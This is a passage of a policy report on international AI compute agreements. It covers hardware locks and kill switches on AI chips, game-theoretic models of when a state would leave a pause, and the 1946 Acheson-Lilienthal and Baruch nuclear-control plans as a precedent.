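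The weakness of this version is its assumption that training needs fast connections between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. As these methods improve, 6,250 separate clusters become more useful for a forbidden training run.

Another fallback would permanently allow approved jobs, such as running models the parties had confirmed to be safe. It would interfere least with civilian life and would not depend on slow connections. But the device would have to recognise the permitted jobs reliably without outside help. Aarne and Petrie expect basic rules of this kind to be very hard to build into early flexHEGs, and think engineers might add them later.

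### Plan A: each side holds the other's switch

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation rather than a forecast, addresses the chips that remain after an AI agreement collapses. In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, describes the plan in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two states would gather almost all AI chips into data centres that both could audit, and would hold back the most dangerous algorithmic improvements while continuing to build more chips.

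Because the stock keeps growing, a breakdown becomes more dangerous with each year the agreement lasts. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave the example of a country that was one year away from superintelligence in 2029 but might be only a month away in 2033. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion five times faster, a slightly lower estimate than the one above, and concludes that the explosion would run 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040.

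Plan A proposes that the new chips should not survive a breakdown of the agreement. Kokotajlo described two ways of doing this and recommended using both. American chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from China, and Chinese chips could likewise depend on codes from the United States. Each country could also build its new data centres abroad, within the other's reach, which he presented as a safeguard for anyone who suspected that the codes had a flaw or a backdoor.

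*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors, describes data centres abroad as the team's chosen method and does not mention codes, while Forethought treats both as part of the plan. The switches are therefore best read as one option within Plan A, and nobody has yet published a finished design for them.

The same post proposes "cold storage", an agreed reserve of chips that each side would return to if the deal broke down. The reserves would be smaller than the stocks in use and would reflect the balance of power before the deal. They could also include models built with costly safety measures, and large numbers of chips that can run only those models. A departing host would keep roughly the computing power it had when it joined, and might also keep some safe AI for civilian use.

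This part of Plan A gives the most direct answer to how much computing power a host should keep, but it may be hard for China to accept. According to Forethought, the United States would have 35% of the world's active computing power in 2040, China 20% and other countries 45%. The United States would have 80% of cold storage, China 8% and other countries 12%. If both sides lost their active chips, the American advantage over China would grow from less than twofold to tenfold. China would therefore have a strong reason not to trigger the mechanism, even after an American violation.

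The post cites a colleague of its author, who estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years. This is one forecaster's judgement, but it explains why so much of the plan deals with failure.

Forethought doubts that the mechanism would work in time. A defector could secretly disable its shut-off circuits beforehand, and if the other side took days to notice the violation, the intelligence explosion might already be over. Forethought is most concerned that the other side would choose not to act, because it would lose its own chips too. When the interviewer raised a similar point with Kokotajlo, he replied that the loss should be huge, so that a state would destroy computing power only to prevent something worse, not over a trade dispute.

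His reply explains why a government would not use the switch lightly, but it does not show that one would use it when it should. A mutual switch is harder to use because if China withholds its codes after an American violation, the United States can withhold codes from China, and the state that kept the agreement suffers the same loss as the one that broke it. A licence that several remaining parties issue to the host, without needing one from the host in return, avoids that problem, but it is much less fair, and the two strongest states would be the least likely to accept it.

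### Who could abuse the switch?

If a state hosts chips with foreign-controlled locks, the licensing parties could use them as leverage in disputes unrelated to AI, refusing to sign licenses until the state changed its trade policy or gave up a territorial claim. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this objection political rather than technical, and expects many states to reject any arrangement that gives one party such leverage.

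China and Nvidia had objected to shut-off features before any treaty proposal included them. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location checks for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should not have kill switches, because a built-in one would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit and the owner could not control. He rejected the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe function, which the owner controls.

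Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure its Chinese customers, and both objections concerned features that one government might impose on another country's users. Under a treaty, the design would be public, engineers from both sides would have examined it, and the host would have agreed to it. That answers the complaint about secrecy but not the one about leverage, since a host can still be blackmailed with a switch it has agreed to.

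Aarne and Petrie's main protection is to divide the power to switch chips off. In one version, a chip keeps running if any one of several major states licenses it, so all of them would have to withhold licences to shut it down. This is a strong defence against coercion by a single rival, but if one of those states leaves the agreement, the others can't shut down its chips because it can license them itself. The arrangement works better when the host is a smaller state, although that host could still keep its chips running if one of the licensing states took its side.

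A voting rule has the opposite bias. Suppose there are nine votes and every decision, whether a new rule or a licence, needs six. A major power would want at least four votes, because the other five could not then impose a rule on it. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto so that they cannot be outvoted. Four votes would not secure the power's own licences, since the other five could refuse to sign them. To guarantee those, it would need six votes of its own, and then nobody could switch off its chips after it left. Drafters therefore cannot fully protect a major power while it is a member and also keep a reliable way to switch off its chips once it leaves.

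Other safeguards would limit what a coercer could achieve. Aarne and Petrie would confine the locks to specialised AI chips and keep them out of personal devices. They would also have states commit, in national law or even in their constitutions, to use the system only against threats to international security. The fallback modes probably offer more protection than these promises, because the host could count on them even if the other parties behaved badly.

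### Faults, attackers and civilian dependence

An expired certificate, a programming error or a broken clock could trigger a shut-off circuit by accident and stop thousands of chips at once. An attacker who found a fault could do the same deliberately, perhaps during a war, and so could a state whose engineers had hidden a fault in the design. Aarne and Petrie warn that a bloc that built the licensing processor for another bloc's chips could leave flaws that let it restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

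Dividing the signing power can protect against a stolen key, depending on how many signatures a chip needs to keep running. If one is enough, a thief with one key can license forbidden chips. If all are needed, an attacker can stop every chip by taking a single signatory offline. Requiring, say, three of five signatures tolerates two lost keys and two stolen ones, so it is better than either extreme for ordinary security. It would not help against a flaw in the circuit that checks the signatures.

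The strongest locks do more damage when triggered by accident. Petrie and Aarne want a flexHEG to disable its chip permanently if someone tries to open the enclosure. A false alarm during routine maintenance would then destroy a working chip, so their design goals also include a low false-alarm rate. A lapsed licence is much easier to fix, because a new signature restores the chip.

Dependence on the chips grows with time. A shutdown at the start of an agreement might mainly interrupt AI companies, but ten years later it might stop hospital systems, payments and power-grid software. Forethought argues that carrying out Plan A's threat would cause certain, enormous and immediate economic losses, and that companies would lobby hard against it.

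The best reply is to separate the chips that serve the public from those that develop new AI. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an approver's veto might apply only to research chips, while chips that run existing services would fall back to rules that prohibit research. If a state left the agreement, the remaining parties could then stop forbidden training without disrupting hospitals. Research chips could also have much shorter licences, because a seven-hour interruption to them costs money but does not endanger patients.

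The separation has to be in the hardware or the rules before the host leaves the agreement, because afterwards the host decides what each building is for. Separation also reduces the pressure on the host's government, which would lose its research programme but keep most of the economic benefits of AI. That is an advantage if the aim is to prevent a dangerous model, though drafters who want the shutdown to punish the host will see it as a weakness.

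### How long would the locks hold?

A seal that only reveals tampering does not deter a host that has openly left the agreement. For promises about a chip's future use, Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware for a treaty should meet the standard of nuclear inspections, where seals expose tampering but cannot prevent it. That standard is reasonable for catching secret violations, but it would not stop a departing host from tampering with its chips.

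Locks that respond to tampering may not hold for long either. Even while an agreement is in force, Aarne and Petrie would not fully trust such locks without some inspections for attempts to break them. After an exit, the inspections end, and the host's engineers can work on the chips openly with the resources of a state.

The host would need to unlock only a small share of its chips. One H100 at 40% utilization performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so 80 of them, fewer than one in a thousand of the host's chips, would pass 10^24 FLOP in a year. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 7,900.

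Much depends on whether the host has to defeat each lock separately. Suppose, for illustration, that its engineers could unlock ten chips a day and that the unlocked chips could work together. The chips would pass a total of 10^24 FLOP after about 76 days and reach 10^26 after about two years. If the engineers instead found one flaw that opened every chip, the chips would reach 10^26 a month later. Locks that share no secret or weakness could therefore add months to the response window for a low compute limit and years for a high one, even if they never completely stopped a determined state.

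A secret flaw would be worse if the state that found it were still a member. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that learns to free its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's, which would make it the only state with unrestricted AI chips. They think this possibility alone could make binding rules unacceptable to major states, and suspect it would also make such agreements less stable than agreements that only verify compliance. The parties could reduce the danger by letting a majority release all chips from the rules in an emergency, but that majority could then also end the agreement.

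### How ready is the technology?

No state could install such a system in December 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a literature review by Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, rated the main components in April.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Licences that use the security features of existing commercial chips | Near-term |
| Licences that resist a state with the chips in its possession | Requires research and development |
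| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires research and development |
| Remote slowdown or disablement | Requires research and development; politically speculative |
| Limits on communication between chips, built into the chips | Speculative |
| Approval by several parties before a training run can start | Speculative |

"Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. A mechanism that "requires research and development" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear path to being built. Ansari used the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. He could not account for secret government work, so the technology might be somewhat more advanced than his ratings.

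The low rating for approval by several parties is the most troublesome one for an agreement that has to keep working after a state leaves. The cryptography for combining signatures is well established, but it is still unsettled who would keep the keys, who would choose the signatories, how much delay the checks would add, and what a chip should do when a signatory does not respond. A departing state would stop responding, so drafters would have to settle the last question in advance.

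Chips with built-in locks would also take years to spread. The review cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that wide deployment would take another four years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with an integrated flexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in the most advanced AI development. Aarne contributed to both estimates, so they are not independent. If manufacturers had started in December 2026, wide deployment would come between mid-2032 and late 2034 by the first estimate, and older chips would be displaced between the second half of 2030 and late 2034 by the second.

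Adding separate components to existing servers would be faster, and changing the chips' firmware to require regular authorisation would be fastest. Petrie and Aarne warn that components added later are easier to separate from the chip, and that a firmware lock is only as strong as the chip's existing security. Both methods would be more useful against a company or a smuggler than against a departing state. Changing the firmware would also require help from the chip's designer, which for Chinese chips would be a Chinese company under the host's authority.

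Some timetables for Plan A look shorter because they cover monitoring rather than shut-off. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the equipment for monitoring data centres is one to two years away. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the plan's own assessment of verification, many essential systems do not exist yet.

Delay could also make locks impractical. Ansari argues that they are practical only while a few companies make all advanced chips, because governments can then require every manufacturer to include them. He expects that concentration to weaken over roughly the time the technology needs to mature.

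The stock of chips without locks keeps growing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If an agreement took effect before locked chips had replaced those without locks, a host that left would keep hardware that nobody else could switch off, unless it had already surrendered that hardware or placed it where the other parties could reach it.

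## When would leaving pay?

Until chips with locks are common, an agreement would last only as long as its host states preferred staying to leaving. There are two formal models of that choice. Aarne and Petrie compare the value of staying with the value of a bet on winning an AI race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how that bet changes as computing power grows during a pause in AI development. Both models describe a state that violates an agreement secretly, so their conditions need some changes to apply to an open exit. Most of their inputs are judgements. The models show which beliefs would make leaving attractive, but not how likely a government is to hold them.

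### The value of winning and the risk of catastrophe

Aarne and Petrie imagine two rival states or blocs. If both keep to the agreement, the balance of power stays roughly as it is and they avoid the major risks from AI. If one breaks it secretly, the other eventually finds out and drops its own limits. They then race until one of them dominates or a catastrophe harms both. The model has four terms:

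- *U(C)* is the value a state places on the continuing agreement. The model sets it at 1.
- *U(W)* is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, relative to U(C). If U(W) is 2, the state values dominance twice as highly as the agreement.
- *P(doom)* is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a destructive war or the loss of control over AI systems. This outcome is worth 0.
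- *P(W|D)* is the probability that a state wins the race, given that it was the first to defect and that no catastrophe occurs.

Losing the race is also worth 0. A state that defects first therefore gains something only if the race does not end in catastrophe and it wins. Staying is worth 1, so the agreement is stable when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. Multiplying U(W) by 1 − P(doom) gives 1.35, and 1 divided by 1.35 is 0.74. A state would therefore have to believe it had at least a 74% chance of winning, or odds of about three to one, for defecting to be worthwhile.

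The value of 1.5 is a compromise. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. The 10% risk starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because the respondents' estimates allowed for possible coordination between states and probably left out lesser catastrophes, such as a great-power war. They add that governments that saw little risk would not negotiate an agreement.

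If the risk is high enough, defecting does not pay even for a state that is certain to beat its rival. To find that level, set P(W|D) to 1, its highest possible value. The condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which rearranges to

P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

Aarne and Petrie's text instead gives the threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality. The two expressions agree only when U(W) is 2. At their value of 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% rather than 67%, so the agreement is safer than their text implies. When U(W) is above 2, their threshold is too low. If U(W) is 3, for example, their expression implies that any risk above 33% is enough to deter defection. But at a risk of 40%, a state with a 60% chance of winning would expect 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.08 from defecting, which is more than it gets by staying.

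The table applies the corrected condition to several values.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Chance of winning at which defecting starts to pay, if the risk of catastrophe is 5% | The same, if the risk is 10% | The same, if the risk is 30% | Risk above which defecting never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 95% | 33% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 71% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 48% | 67% |
| 10 | 11% | 11% | 14% | 90% |

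When winning is worth three times as much as the agreement, a state with no better than a 50% chance of winning would still defect at all three levels of risk. Stability therefore depends heavily on governments not wanting dominance very much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) builds a similar game that also allows the losses from a race to exceed the gains from winning it.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that treating defeat as being as bad as catastrophe is unrealistic, because most states would rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. Correcting this makes defection more tempting. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in their example would fall from 74% to 68%.

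The limit also matters for a state that is already well ahead. Aarne and Petrie write that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join an agreement, given plausible values for the other terms. With the values in their example, it would not join, because racing would be worth 1.08 times as much as the agreement. For it to join, the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 17% instead of 10%, or the weaker side would have to offer concessions that raised the agreement's value to the leader by at least 8%. The leader would need the same concessions to stay in.

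### Why an agreement that is easy to leave may last longer

Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare two kinds of agreement. In a verification-only agreement, devices report what the chips do but do not stop the owner from breaking the rules. In a hardware-locked agreement, the chips are built to block forbidden work. They conclude that the verification-only agreement would probably be more stable.

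They reason that everyone can leave a verification-only agreement equally fast. If one side detects the other's violation within weeks, it can lift its own limits the same day. The violator then leads by only a few weeks, so if the two sides are otherwise equal, its chance of winning stays close to 50%. In their example, defecting at those odds is worth 0.68, compared with 1 for staying.

A state that secretly escapes a hardware lock can gain a longer lead, because its rivals first have to discover the breach and then find a way to free their own chips. If that delay raised the state's chance of winning to 80%, defecting would be worth 1.08.

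This comparison leaves out the chance that the escape fails. If a failed attempt were discovered and set off an even race, worth 0.68, the state would need to be about 80% sure of success before trying, even if success made it likely to win. It would not need to be that sure if it could try without being noticed. The argument against locks is therefore strongest if states can test escape methods privately on their own chips, as a host with enough spare chips could.

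It also applies to secret escape rather than open exit. A host that openly leaves a verification-only agreement can use its chips at once, whereas working locks would keep them restricted. The other states would be at a disadvantage only if they could not unlock their own chips without the departing state's signature. For open exit, the most stable arrangement would combine locks that hold after a state leaves with a quick way for the remaining states to unlock their chips.

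Aarne and Petrie identify one case in which locks would be more stable even against secret violations. If a state could do catastrophic damage or gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a short time, the other states' freedom to respond would help little. With nearly real-time verification, the violator might have to do this within hours. In April 2025, they did not consider that particularly plausible.

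The growth in computing power that Forethought expects under Plan A could make it plausible that a state would gain by leaving. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the pause would take about two weeks after a breakdown in 2033, and perhaps a day after one in 2040. Researchers would also publish even the algorithms that Plan A keeps out of use, which would add to the danger because a state that broke the agreement could adopt them almost at once.

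A reader of Forethought's LessWrong post objected that more computing power cannot shorten every step of research. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, adding chips will not produce it sooner. The objection is a good reason to doubt the one-day figure, but a race lasting a few months would still be much faster than the one the agreement postponed.

Aarne and Petrie recognise the same danger in verification-only agreements. Every member would have large amounts of unrestricted computing power that it could switch to forbidden methods as soon as the agreement failed. They note that this could make the agreement more stable, because defection is less attractive when the race that follows would be more dangerous. But if the agreement broke down anyway, catastrophe would be more likely.

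Fear can also cause a breakdown that neither side wants. Suppose, with the example's values, that leaving first gives a state a 65% chance of winning. Leaving first is then worth 0.88, less than a lasting agreement, but a state whose rival leaves first can expect only 0.47. A government that thought its rival more than 23% likely to leave first would therefore do better to leave first itself. If leaving first gave only a 55% chance of winning, that threshold would rise to 66%. Reducing the advantage of leaving first therefore weakens the incentive to leave out of fear as well as the incentive to leave for gain.

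### How a pause shortens the response window

Aarne and Petrie's model does not include a timeline. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, adds one by modelling a leading country and a follower six months behind.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from what the leader has already done. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because as the gap narrows there is less left to copy and the follower has to rely more on its own slower research.

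For a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed, Gan derives the formula

catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, *u* is about 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the original lead. The full model also lets research speed up as computing power grows and AI systems improve.

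In an agreed pause, both countries stop developing more capable AI but continue safety research. The gap between them stays the same while their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that starts one year into the pause has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but twice the research capacity. It catches up in 8.61 months instead of 12. A programme that starts after two years catches up in 5.74 months.

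A fixed deadline for detecting violations therefore becomes inadequate as the pause continues. Detection within ten months would be soon enough at the start, but a year into the pause, the follower would overtake the leader before the ten months were up.

### Why the agreement runs out at month 18.9

Gan next asks whether both governments would want to keep such an agreement. Their payoffs, in arbitrary units, are the same for each country.

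| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries keep pausing | 2.5 each |
| One advances and the other fails to respond in time | 3.2 for the country that advances, 0.6 for the other |
| Both race | 1.0 each |

These numbers are calculated from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth 4, which the two countries split equally unless one breaks out and takes all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country's payoff when both pause is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and the payoff from a successful breakout is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

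Monitoring has to be strong enough to remove the temptation to break out. Suppose that inspectors would discover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and that the other country has *w* months in which a finding would still be useful. The programme escapes discovery for that long with probability e^(−*mw*). A country caught in time ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one that escapes gets 3.2. Breaking out does not pay if

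3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) ≤ 2.5.

Solving this gives *m* ≥ 0.383/*w*, which is the *deterrence bound*. The shorter the window, the more intensive the monitoring has to be.

Each country must also gain at least as much from pausing instead of racing as it loses to monitoring. The gain is 1.5 and the loss is 27*m*, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. This limit is the *participation bound*.

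Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, the *critical window*, which Gan calculates as 6.89 months from the unrounded figures. If the window is shorter, monitoring that deters a violation costs more than the agreement is worth.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Findings per month needed to deter it | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs | Better than a race, worth 1.0? |
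|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Catch-up time falls to the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, Gan's two countries would no longer both choose the agreement, even though neither has advanced and the gap between them is unchanged.

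This calculation assumes that the leader can restart its own development as soon as it learns of a violation. If restarting takes a month, the follower's catch-up time must be at least 7.89 months, and the limit comes earlier, at month 14.8. A two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the agreement's life by about four months.

Cheaper monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile for longer. At half the cost, and with no response delay, it remains worthwhile until month 31.8, but at twice the cost the agreement never starts.

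The deterrence bound is also a low standard. At that level of monitoring, inspectors would catch only 32% of secret programmes in time. That is enough to make a breakout no better than staying, but 68% of attempts would still succeed. Cutting the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would require 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate either country would pay for. Governments that saw even a single breakout as a catastrophe would want this stronger protection, but in Gan's example they could not afford it.

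### How far the date depends on assumptions

The model's structure makes the window shrink, because more computing power lets the follower cover the same gap faster. The date of month 18.9 depends on inputs that Gan chose for illustration or took from other people's judgements.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's lag | 6 months | Judgement by the AI Futures Project |
| Catch-up time when the leader stops | 12 months | Judgement by the AI Futures Project |
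| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption |
| Effect on research | Four times the computing power doubles the speed | Assumption |
| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | 81% at first | Result of fitting the model to the inputs above |
| Payoffs and chances of catastrophe in the game | As described above | Assumption |
| Cost of monitoring | 27 per unit | Assumption |
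| Time before a breakout by the leader is decisive | 12 months | Assumption |

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Faster growth in computing power would bring the limit forward, to month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months, even without a response delay.

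The date also depends on what counts as a decisive breakout. Gan treats a breakout as decisive once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In the same scenario, however, a leader that restarted only after the full 36-month pause would still be the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower's temporary lead would therefore matter only if the follower could use it, for example in a military confrontation.

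A more dangerous race can make the threat that deters violations less credible. Aarne and Petrie assume that a state always abandons its limits after discovering a violation. In Gan's main example that is rational, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. But Gan also tests the much higher risks from the underlying takeoff scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to race is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement is viable only from then until month 10.4.

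Aarne and Petrie conclude that a higher P(doom) makes an agreement safer. A higher P(doom) discourages a state from starting a race, but it also discourages the state's rival from racing in response. A government that expected no response might see leaving as less dangerous than the model implies.

Safety research has a similarly mixed effect. If the agreement requires both countries to do the same safety research, Gan calculates that the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because staying becomes safer. That calculation leaves the risks after a breakout unchanged. In its main case, however, Gan's companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats safety knowledge as lasting, so work on early models continues to protect later ones. A departing state would take that knowledge with it. In Aarne and Petrie's example, when the risk of a race is 30%, a state needs a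 95% chance of winning before defecting is worthwhile. Cutting that risk to 5% would lower the required chance to 70%. Research that makes AI safer could therefore make leaving more tempting, unless it raised the value of staying by at least as much.

### What changes when a state leaves openly

The rest of this section applies the two models to open exit, which is this report's own extension of them.

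Gan's condition for a successful response is that the detection delay plus the response delay is shorter than the follower's catch-up time. In an open exit the detection delay is zero, which leaves only the response delay. The other states still have to decide what to do, lift their own limits, reassign chips and staff, and restart work they may have stopped years earlier.

Monitoring then no longer affects the calculation. If the others respond within the catch-up time, the departing follower gets the 1.0 from a race instead of the 2.5 from staying. If they respond too late or not at all, it gets 3.2. A follower would therefore have to see at least a 68% chance of a late or missing response for leaving openly to be the better choice. That estimate depends on how ready and willing the other governments are to respond, so better recorders would not change it.

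If the follower's programme were no larger than in Gan's main example, a well-prepared leader would have time to respond. Two years into the pause, the follower would need 5.74 months to catch up, so a two-month response would arrive with 3.7 months to spare. A six-month response would come too late from about month 23 onwards. With a two-month delay, secret violation undermines the agreement from month 10.9.

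A host can leave the other parties less time to respond by starting its programme secretly and withdrawing openly later. If the programme needs 8.61 months and the host has already worked on it for three, the others will have 5.6 months left when it announces its withdrawal. A notice period gives them more time, if the host respects it.

Unlike a follower, a leader that leaves does not have to catch up with anyone, so the time it needs depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Gan provides a formula for two countries of equal capability and also applies it to the leader. If a decisive lead is the progress a full-speed programme makes in its first 12 months, a state that leaves one year into the pause reaches it in 7.0 months, and one that leaves after two years reaches it in 3.9 months. These times are shorter than the follower's, and the United States would be the state most likely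 to benefit from them.

In Aarne and Petrie's model, leaving openly removes most of the advantage of surprise. If the states are equals and can respond at once, the departing state's chance of winning, P(W|D), is close to 50%, and leaving is worth 0.68 in their example. That chance rises above 50% if the departing state has more usable chips, better algorithms or a faster start than its rivals. Control of the hosted hardware directly affects how many usable chips it has.

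### What the hosted hardware adds

In Gan's main example, the follower's own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. This figure comes from fitting the model, not from counting chips, so it may reflect less productive research as well as less hardware. A secret programme would also have to stay small enough to escape notice, whereas a host that leaves openly can use every chip on its territory.

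Gan also considers a follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader. It catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. If it starts one year into the pause, it needs 2.37 months, and if it starts two years in, it needs 1.22 months. These figures leave out diffusion, so a host that could also learn from the leader's methods would catch up faster.

Gan's general formula gives the times for smaller stocks of chips. With Gan's growth rate and a six-month lag, it becomes

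catch-up time in months = 12 × log₂(1 + 0.293 × 2^(−*d*/12) / √*s*),

where *d* is the number of months since the pause began and *s* is the host's usable computing power as a share of the leader's. The last column of the table shows how late in the pause a host could leave and still face a response in time, if responding took two months.

| Host's computing power as a share of the leader's | Catch-up time if it leaves at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Latest exit that a two-month response can answer |
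|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.3 months | 6.6 months | 3.6 months | Month 35 |
| 25% | 8.0 months | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | Month 27 |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | Month 21 |
| 100% | 4.4 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months | Month 15 |

A host that leaves openly gives up secrecy in exchange for scale. This is a bad exchange for a host with only a small programme, because the others learn of the breach at once and have most of a year to act. With half the leader's computing power, the host needs only 3.3 months after a year of the pause, so a slower response fails even though the others knew from the first day.

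The figures apply to a host that can use its new computing power as productively as the leader would. A host with many chips but few experienced engineers would take longer. So would a host whose chips were still partly locked, since *s* includes only the chips it can use for forbidden work.

Freeing its own chips would usually help a host more than seizing foreign ones. Suppose a host starts the pause with half the leader's computing power and has 15% of the leader's chips on its territory. It would catch up in 6.0 months using only its own chips, or in 5.4 months if it also seized the foreign ones, which would bring it to 65% of the leader's original computing power. The gain is small because Gan assumes diminishing returns to computing power. The leader would also restart more slowly without those chips, which would add to the host's advantage.

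The same formula can be used to estimate what Plan A's threat to disable chips could achieve. Under the shares that Forethought reports for 2040, China would have 57% as much computing power as the United States before the threat was carried out and 10% afterwards. If a Chinese programme was six months behind at the start of a pause, and the United States disabled the chips before China caught up, the catch-up time would rise from 5.7 months to 11.3, roughly doubling the time available for a response.

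Computing power would not have to keep growing during a pause. Forethought prefers an agreement that stops the production of new chips and lets AI advance slowly through better software. In Gan's model, the catch-up time would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing. The main drawbacks Forethought sees are that progress through software may be harder to make safe than progress through more computing power, and that new software can leak to secret projects more easily than hardware can. It still leans towards limiting hardware first, because states could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would be very reluctant to destroy existing chips.

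Spare capacity also helps the states that stay. If they had to build a new data centre before responding, even the four months that Finke takes as the fastest construction time would use up almost all of the 4.4 months in Gan's equal-computing case, and after one year of the pause it would be too late.

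## Where should the hardware stand?

The number of chips a departing host can use depends largely on how many are inside its borders when it leaves. Negotiators can influence that number by agreeing where members may build data centres and chip factories. American officials faced a similar question in 1946 about where to put nuclear plants, and they assumed that a state might one day seize the plants on its soil.

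### The 1946 plan for atomic plants

In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, written by consultants to the US State Department including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own and run all dangerous nuclear facilities, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. States could still operate safer ones, such as research reactors, under licence.

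The consultants wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the country where a plant stood. They wanted the authority's charter to spread plants and stockpiles so that nations stayed in "strategic balance". If one nation seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs, and "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". The seizure would also be an "instantaneous dramatic danger signal", and the consultants estimated that the seizing state would need a year or more after it to make enough weapons to affect a war.

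That year of warning depended on geography, but also on the authority keeping stockpiles small, designing plants that were hard to convert, and "denaturing" its uranium and plutonium, which meant treating them so that nobody could use them in a bomb without much further processing. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, point out that such denaturing is not technically possible, although experts believed at the time that it was. The real response window would therefore probably have been shorter than the consultants thought. AI chips can be used without any processing, so an AI agreement that copied the geographical balance would need something else, such as locks on the chips, to provide a year of warning.

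In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a harsher version to the UN. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no great power able to veto the punishment. Under his plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States gave up little until later. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have abandoned the process partway through without losing much. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, starting with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones within three months.

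The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals in December by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The US Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

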